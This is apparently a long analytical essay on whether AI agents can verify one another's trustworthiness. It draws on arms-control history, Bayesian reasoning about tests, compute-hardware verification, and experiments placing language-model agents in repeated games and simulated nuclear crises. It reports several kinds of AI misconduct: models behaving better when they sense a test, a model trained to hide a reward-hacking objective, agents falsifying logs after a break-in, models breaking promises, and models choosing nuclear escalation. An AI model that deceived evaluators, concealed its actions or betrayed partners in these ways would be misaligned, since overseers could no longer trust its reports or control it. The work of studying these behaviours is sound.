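However many of the usual tests B passes, A's estimate of the chance of betrayal cannot fall below about 2.6%, so A should keep guarding. To bring the estimate below 1%, A would need B to pass a different kind of test, and a single one would be enough if it caught at least 62% of the betrayers who can pass the usual test.

Real tests also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest agents and A runs it every week, an honest B has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

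A check can also deter B from cheating by reducing what B expects to gain from it. Suppose B values keeping the agreement at 50, a successful secret build-up of weapons at 90, and getting caught at 10. Cheating gives B no expected advantage if A has at least a 50% chance of catching the build-up in time. If B valued success at 450, A would need about a 91% chance.

Coe and Vaynman show in a formal model that if inspection has no harmful side effects, A never needs a 100% chance of detecting cheating, because B gains something from the agreement and would lose it if caught. A has to watch B more closely if B could arm quickly, or if a little cheating would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is therefore easier to police than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance much less.

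### How well anyone can check an AI's intentions

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, so a betrayer that passes every test is a realistic worry. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that extra training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often referred to the possibility of a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models behave better. A therefore couldn't use 0.4% as its estimate of p.

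*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, may help with this. For Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. If researchers have found the right internal activity, this method could catch some agents that would otherwise pass the tests and later betray their partners.

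In another study from that year, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three uncovered it. Those three could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. If B is a rival, it may give A no more access than the fourth team had.

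Researchers can measure how well such methods work only on models whose faults they already know, usually because they planted those faults themselves. A highly capable agent that had developed its own plan and wanted to hide it might be much harder to catch. So A doesn't yet have a reliable value of c to use in Bayes' rule for a test of intentions.

Governments and developers have begun to treat deceptive models as a practical problem. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that Chinese safety guidance now names models that deceive evaluators as a risk. It also describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with continuing access to models during training, which could let them notice a bad goal before the model can hide it. Chinese regulators can inspect training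 data and algorithms, but current rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role.

Records of a model's actions are easier to interpret than its goals, but an agent may be able to change those records. In 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A should therefore rely only on records that B's agents can't write to.

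### Whether displayed code is genuine

B could show A the code of a trustworthy program but run a different one. The earlier argument that advanced agents will go to war depended on this danger. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that an agent has to demonstrate that the code it shares actually governs its behaviour.

The main reply is that A can examine the machine as well as the text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips with built-in security features that can record which programs they run. A would then have to trust whoever made the chips. If B or one of its suppliers made them, A would need a way to check that the finished chip matches its published design, and that problem is still unsolved.

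Outside devices could avoid some of the difficulty of checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips so it can be checked later. As the title suggests, the aim is to do this without a processor that both sides must trust.

A could also rerun a random sample of B's declared work on a small cluster that both sides guard, and compare the results with what B reported. If B had replaced 1% of its declared work with something else, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. But a rerun can't show what B's program would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Even if A knows exactly which neural network B is running, it may not know what goals that network would pursue.

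These methods make faking much harder than the original objection implied. Writing a false program is easy, but B would also have to get past checks that use chips, sensors and repeated calculations. It would be easier for B to run the honest program where A is looking and a different one in a building that A doesn't know about.

### Finding computers that nobody has declared

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking how states use their declared computers and checking that they have no undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden computers will be the first part of an AI agreement to fail.

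They draw on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

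Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous system from 50,000 to 5,000, B could move its work to a data centre small enough that satellites might miss it.

New chips are easier to track because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

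Several imperfect checks can together catch most violations. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, using security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each layer caught only half of all violators, and the layers were fully independent, the six together would miss one violator in 64. If none of them found anything, a 5% chance of a violation would fall to about 0.08%.

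An undeclared data centre would have no network taps or power meters that report to A. If only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could reveal it, the chance of a violation would fall from 5% to about 0.7%. The true figure would be higher if the same few loyal employees could defeat all three.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring, trade data and physical inspection among the verification tools available now. But it says the tools treaties would need most are still in development, including chips that meter their own use and proofs of how a developer trained a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would first need major investments. Baker and colleagues also think six working layers are achievable,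 but warn that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based ones today.

Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on chips, because a new algorithm can fit in an email. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking such limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements. Experts who spoke to VOA expected the current US–China talks to produce at most a system for reporting incidents.

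### Whether capability helps the inspector or the deceiver

Greater capability could help the inspector if advanced AIs let rivals examine copies of them, as Clifton suggested.

It may also be enough for honest agents to be *able* to prove that they are honest. Suppose B has a strength from 1 to 10 and can prove it without giving anything up. If its strength is 10, B will prove it, so A can infer that an agent that offers no proof has a strength of 9 or less. An agent with a strength of 9 then has a reason to prove it too, and so on down the scale, until only the weakest agent has nothing to gain from proving its strength, a process economists call *unraveling*. The same reasoning would apply to peaceful intentions if a peaceful agent could prove them.

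Unraveling, where agents disclose because silence counts against them, can stop if the proof takes a lot of resources to produce, if A doubts that B can provide one, or if the proof would reveal something else B needs to hide. B's silence is then weaker evidence against it.

Those who expect the deceiver to win can point out that B needs only one trick that A, the inspector, hasn't anticipated. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* adds that better AI helps inspectors notice a forbidden training run, but also helps them infer secrets they were never meant to learn and helps the other side evade them. More efficient algorithms could let a developer obey a limit on computing power and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent.

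How well A can check on B probably depends on what A is checking and how capable each side is. A large data centre needs electricity and gives off heat however clever B is, so better sensors and analysis should help A find it. B's intentions are harder to check, because a more capable B can use its extra ability to work out what A wants to see. Two equally capable AIs may be able to examine each other fairly well, but humans inspecting a much more capable AI would have to trust tests that it may understand better than they do.

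Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure and commitment could make conflict worse, even if perfecting both would remove these causes of conflict. For example, an agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them and then have to carry some out.

### How inspection can endanger the inspected

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks treats each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government would accept.

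Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security when agent A monitors whether agent B is keeping an agreement. A has to see enough to deter B from cheating. But if A sees too much, it may gain more by using that information against B than by keeping the agreement.

Suppose B could hide weapons at any one of 20 sites, and A needs a 50% chance of finding them, so it must inspect at least 10. Attacking B is worth 40 to A at first, keeping the agreement is worth 60, and each inspection reveals secrets that add 4 to the value of attacking. B can then safely allow only five inspections, so no agreement works. If each inspection added only 1, B could safely allow inspections of all 20 sites.

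Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so nobody needed inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain resisted them partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had become.

Weapons inspections can help disarm a country and still miss some of what it hides, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon and had hidden the extent of its programme from the United States. The United Nations sent inspectors after the war, and Iraq gave up its programmes by 1996. But for years it had concealed parts of the nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. These were discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law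 defected over a family dispute.

The inspectors also never convinced the United States that the programmes had ended. In 2002, American intelligence agencies still believed that Iraq was pursuing forbidden weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find much because Iraq was so good at hiding things.

Iraq made matters worse by obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The same agency had the job of hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so what inspectors learned about a palace could also be used to attack it.

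Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Suppose they began with even odds that Iraq was hiding weapons, and thought that a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent one only 10%. Obstruction would then make guilt 90% likely. But if an innocent Iraq would have obstructed inspectors 80% of the time out of fear of a coup, the probability should have risen only to about 53%.

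Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war wouldn't have happened. That is hard to prove, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Even a perfect search would have shown only that it had no forbidden weapons at the time, and continuing inspections would have had to deal with its intentions.

An AI that opens itself to inspection may take an even greater risk. If A can read all of B's code, A can search for a flaw that would let it disable B. Inspecting a data centre might also reveal how fast a country could expand its computing power and which sites are used for military work. War on the Rocks points out that an adversary can store what it learns and analyse it later with better AI, so B can't be sure how much it is giving away.

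### Revealing only what the agreement needs

One remedy is to design a check that reveals only one fact. In the 1980s, the United States first asked for inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't safely accept them itself. It later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides eventually agreed on inspections that were still intrusive, but both now considered the risk small enough to sign the treaty.

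A neutral inspector could serve the same purpose by telling A only whether B had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's infiltration of the UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a method that needs no neutral inspector. In a version of their example with invented numbers, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would reduce each one's payoff by 10. B has a 60% chance of winning if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Only B knows whether it is strong, and A thinks there is a 20% chance that it is.

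A strong B expects 50 from a war and a weak B expects 20. A can safely demand 50, or it can demand 80 and fight if B is strong. The larger demand is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 to A, so A takes the risk.

A strong B could avoid the war by letting A measure its strength. But B has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspection would reveal which. If A made a surprise attack on the right place, A would gain 10 and B would lose 25. If A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 20, so it won't attack if it has to guess. If B allows the inspection, A will demand 50 and then attack the weak point, which leaves B with 25, so B would rather fight and get an expected 50.

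Under *conditional disclosure*, B reveals its strength and its weak point only if A has already bound itself to use the information fairly. For example, A could commit not to exploit the weak point, and to take only 45 if B is strong but still take 80 if B is weak. A strong B then gets 55 instead of 50, a weak B is no worse off, and A's expected payoff rises from 70 to 73.

The general version uses programs that read one another's code. If every agent submits the agreed program, the programs all disclose their agents' information and carry out the bargain. If one agent submits a different program, the others share information only among themselves and act together to limit that agent's payoff. They withhold their information because the agent could use it to defend itself better.

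DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, as in Tennenholtz's result, the threat of punishment can keep agents to a bargain, even when they have private information. The agents therefore always have an equilibrium that avoids wasteful conflict, but they could fail to reach it if they choose different bargains.

The proof assumes that agents can withhold private information but can't fake it, and that they can make fully binding commitments. It also assumes that they share a source of random numbers and start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet these assumptions.

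Their program based on Oesterheld's simulation method doesn't need an exact match, but it sometimes cooperates or discloses information without checking. If it does so 1% of the time, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program. That is a small gain in most disputes, but if B's secret could let A destroy B, even a 1% chance of disclosing it and getting nothing in return may be too risky.

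Reading another agent's code can reveal the secrets that the code is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that A and B put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other completely, but they would report only what the programs had agreed to disclose and do. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. A and B would then have to check that the environment had no hidden way to send messages, which brings back the unsolved problem of checking a finished chip against its design.

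## How current AI agents behave when they must trust one another

Researchers have put AI agents built on language models into many of the situations A and B have faced so far. The experiments below show how current agents respond when a partner may betray them and when they could gain by betraying a partner. None of these experiments could cause an agent a real total loss.

### Repeated games with an uncertain end

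In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros tested whether models betray more when they expect a match to end sooner. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they betrayed each other. If only one betrayed, that player got 5 points and the other got 0. Each agent knew the payoffs, the recent moves in the match and the chance that the match would end after each round, but it couldn't send messages. The main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. Over five phases, the more successful players gained more copies.

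With these payoffs, as calculated earlier, the threat of permanent retaliation deters betrayal only if the chance of the match ending after each round is at most 50%. Cooperation therefore makes sense when that chance is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
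| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it died out by the third phase. Both models are now old. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 2% and 96% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Models also differ in how they respond to a betrayal. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal, the permanent retaliation described earlier, so even an accidental betrayal would end the partnership. In a separate tournament run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Claude 3 Haiku often went back to cooperating with partners that had exploited it, so a partner could profit by exploiting it repeatedly.

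Changing partners repeatedly also removes the threat of retaliation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners were shuffled. Most of the models cooperated about as much either way. Qwen cooperated in every round, while Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with shuffled partners.

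This could be good news for an agent that wouldn't survive a betrayal, since it needs partners that behave well even when nobody can punish them. But the experiment doesn't show why these models cooperate, so we can't use it to predict when they would stop.

### When one attack ends the game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a game in which every agent chooses in each period to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks, so the victim can never hit back. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but gave no numerical payoffs, so an agent couldn't calculate how much future peace would make up for a missed chance to attack.

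Chupilkin had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each play 20 games of each version. Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but the agents knew this in only one version.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average number of peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two agents, unknown end, public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
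| Three agents, unknown end | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known end after ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |

When the agents knew which period was the last, every game ended in an attack, usually long before that period. The same unravelling made the last exchange of equipment dangerous for A and B. Some of the increase with three agents is to be expected, because one more agent could attack.

In the first two versions, nearly all the attacks came in the first period, and pairs that got past it almost always stayed at peace. For these agents, the risk of betrayal was more like A's doubt about whether B had been a committed betrayer all along than a risk that returned in full every period. A peaceful start would partly resolve that doubt.

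Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate each other's restraint. This is doubtful as the main explanation, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all the attacks had happened by then. Most of the drop from 65% to 42.5% must therefore come from agents that hadn't yet read any messages. Expecting to talk may have made them more patient, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem friendlier.

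### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave the agents a much more detailed scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with over 300 turns in total. On each turn, both sides publicly signalled what they would do and then privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

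Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an attack or threat that was already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when losing.

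Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had publicly signaled 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. But these averages would have misled an opponent, because Claude's reliability varied with the stakes. Its signals were accurate 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis had turned nuclear, 60–70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the end, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack. Small exchanges can help one agent learn about another, but the earlier behavior of both Claude and GPT-5.2 was a poor guide to what they did when much more was at stake.

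This is weaker evidence about first strikes than it may seem. The scenarios differed in story, deadline and stakes all at once, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of a deadline can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario. The effect of fearing a first strike can't be either. The models were also playing assigned characters, including a leader inclined to take risks, so some of the aggression may come from the roles.

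### Promises that agents can break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each set-up. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, heard the other announcements and then chose its action. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, were instructed to maximise their own outcome.

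One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma in which five players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. If only one player orders an expensive meal, that player gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each.

In this game, groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their promises, and every agent ended up with 2. Groups of Llama 4 agents broke 98.4%, but each agent earned 2.99 because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. A high rate of broken promises therefore doesn't always mean a high rate of betrayal, and A has to check whether B acts more or less cooperatively than it promised.

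Mixed groups did worse for the more trusting model. The payoffs below are averages per round, with the single agent announcing first.

| Group | The single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama 4, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama 4, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama 4 tended to order a cheap meal when the other agents announced they would, but they then ordered expensive ones. Its results did not improve over the ten rounds, although it could see every broken promise. Announcing last gave it more information but lowered its payoff further, to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

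Claude and GPT-5.2 didn't exploit each other. In the first round, both usually promised to order a cheap meal and then ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully saying they would order the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They had learned to predict each other accurately, but they never got the payoff of 3 each that cooperation would have given them.

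The same models were much more honest in other games. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, so it had little to gain by misleading the others. It broke 61.9% of its promises in a game where one agent had to accept a loss to save the whole group. An agent's honesty in one kind of situation therefore does not reliably predict its honesty in another.

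In the games where agents broke promises most often, those that did so had usually written in their private plans that they would. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice. If written plans do reflect this, A could foresee many betrayals by reading B's plans, but B might write different plans if it knew that A was reading them.

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise and then gave them a single decision in each of the same six games. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases, and most didn't mention doing so in their written reasoning. But the experimenters wrote the promises, and models may be less likely to keep promises they didn't make.

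### Programs that agents can read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can cooperate by reading each other's code, as in program equilibrium. They first showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

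That accuracy is impressive, but far too low for an agent that can accept only a 1% risk of total loss. Some of the errors consist of distrusting a safe program, which would not expose the agent to betrayal. However, nobody had written these programs to fool a language model.

In the second part, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair's programs played a ten-round game in each of ten stages. The agents could study the opponent's last program before writing a new one, and the new programs could read each other's code while they played. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive wherever it helped.

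The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to make much use of misleading code. But they didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents that avoided deception lost only a moderate amount to the others and often wrote code to defend themselves.

However, the programs mostly stopped reading each other after the first stage and relied on simple rules like tit for tat, which help only an agent that survives the first betrayal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would write something like FairBot if a single mistake could ruin it.

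Cooperation also depended on the game. The researchers simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents could last. In a second game, players moved around a grid and could raise their own score by taking coins that lowered the other player's score by twice as much. In that game, agents that pursued only their own score replaced both of the other types.

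### Whether more capable models cooperate more

The results conflict.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and the newer 2.5 Flash, 10% chance of ending | Cooperation was higher in the newer model (63% and 85%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o mini, 10% chance of ending | Cooperation was slightly higher in the newer model (81% and 88%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a 10% and a 75% chance of ending | Cooperation fell from 85% to 2% |
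| Llama 4 and the newer GPT-5.2, each splitting a bill with its own copies | The newer model did worse (2.99 and 2.00 per round) |

One explanation is that more capable models respond more closely to incentives. They would then cooperate more when they expect many further interactions, and betray more when they expect few or when a partner can't punish them. Gemini fits this explanation, but GPT-4o mini doesn't. The models also differ in ways other than capability, such as how companies trained them to treat people, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs both between companies and between generations of models.

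Longer reasoning is easier to study, because researchers can change how much a model reasons without changing the model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% for their similarity to their partner in a prisoner's dilemma. A high score can lead models to cooperate, as the argument from similar reasoning would suggest, and their choices followed this theory more closely when they reasoned more. This would make an agent more predictable, but it should also lead the agent to betray a partner that isn't similar enough.

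### Copies and rivals

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents had coordinated during the Hugging Face break-in. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can work together outside a laboratory game, even in ways their developer didn't want. But all the agents came from OpenAI, so they probably had similar training, and they may have had little to gain by betraying one another. Agents from rival companies that profit at each other's expense could have more to gain.

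The experiment with similarity scores gives some reason to expect less cooperation between rivals. But the score was only a number in the instructions, and Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models cooperated even when the instructions said that a score existed but wasn't available. These models may have been responding to the mere suggestion of similarity, which a dishonest rival could exploit by falsely claiming to be similar. Similarity also increased cooperation much less in a game with more than two players.

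Agents from the same developer don't always cooperate either. In Chupilkin's experiment, each model played against itself, and 65% of the two-agent games without messages still ended in an attack. An agent that doesn't know it is facing a copy can't infer from their similarity that the other will act as it does. Five copies of GPT-5.2 also failed to cooperate by ordering cheap meals, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated each other no worse than GPT-5.2 treated its own copies.

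Shi and colleagues report from *CoopEval* (2026) that repeated play increased cooperation less when agents' partners varied. Agents in a dispute over power plants would probably have different owners, so tests with mixed groups are a better guide to how they would behave, but few exist so far.

### How to judge these experiments

Language models' training data probably contains much about the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to play tit for tat. A model may repeat that advice without being able to apply it in a negotiation over data centres. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers less useful in their tournaments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that replacing the names in their programs with meaningless ones hardly affected the models' accuracy. Both studies took good precautions, but a model can still recognise the game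 from its payoffs.

We also can't assume that models behave like the people in older experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a prisoner's dilemma, where the usual cooperation rate for people is 20–50%. Every model either cooperated much more than that or did not cooperate at all.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the incentives. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round games against themselves. They multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't affect which choice is best. Grok 4.20's cooperation still ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. The language of the instructions also changed the results.

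Two of the models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". For Qwen, the difference was 68 percentage points at most of the payoff scales. Han and colleagues don't establish why. The story was about suspects under interrogation, so the models may have read "cooperative" as meaning helpful to the police.

How a question is asked can also determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The researchers therefore had models choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10 in a fictional conflict, where 10 meant a launch. A model's refusal to discuss an attack may be a poor guide to what it would do when the attack is one option on a list.

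The stakes in all these games are only described, so a model loses nothing by choosing badly. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about serious dangers such as military escalation, and the models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 39% of them. People behave differently when they play for imaginary money, but it isn't clear what would count as a real loss for a language model.

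A model may also realise it is being tested. In the tests of covert rule-breaking described earlier, models that suspected a test behaved better. A game could instead make models look less trustworthy than they are, because a model told to maximise its score may betray a fictional partner more readily than a real one. A result deserves more confidence if it holds under new names, new wording, different payoff scales and a setting that looks like ordinary work. None of the experiments above passes all of these checks.

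### The experiment that is missing

A needs a comparison in which an agent is told how likely its partner is to betray it, and only the amount the agent would lose changes. Several experiments come close, but none of these studies includes that comparison.

Han and colleagues varied the stakes by a factor of 100,000, but they scaled gains and losses together, so the break-even probability stayed the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes an ordinary stag hunt and a riskier one. A player can accept up to a 33% chance of being let down in the ordinary game and up to 25% in the riskier one. Both limits are far above the small risks that matter when betrayal would be ruinous.

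*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) varied the risk instead, by having an older model, Mixtral, play against an opponent that betrayed at random with a fixed probability. Mixtral betrayed more often as the opponent's betrayal rate rose to about 40%, but its behaviour changed little above that. When the rate was below 30%, as a 1% risk would be, Mixtral's choices varied a great deal and often depended on the opponent's first move.

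A better test would offer the agent a fallback worth 80 and an agreement worth 100, state the chance of betrayal, and vary only the payoff for being betrayed.

| Payoff for being betrayed | Break-even probability | Better choice at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Rely on the partner |
| −900 | 2% | Rely on the partner |
| −9,900 | 0.2% | Guard |

A model that relies on its partner in all three cases is ignoring the size of the possible loss, while one that always protects itself against betrayal is too cautious and misses good agreements. Current models could probably calculate the right choice, so researchers would also need a version in which the agent has to estimate the risk from its partner's behaviour. They could then give two agents from different companies the same choice, with each told what the other stands to lose. This would show whether fear of each other makes the agents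 protect themselves against a risk they would otherwise accept.
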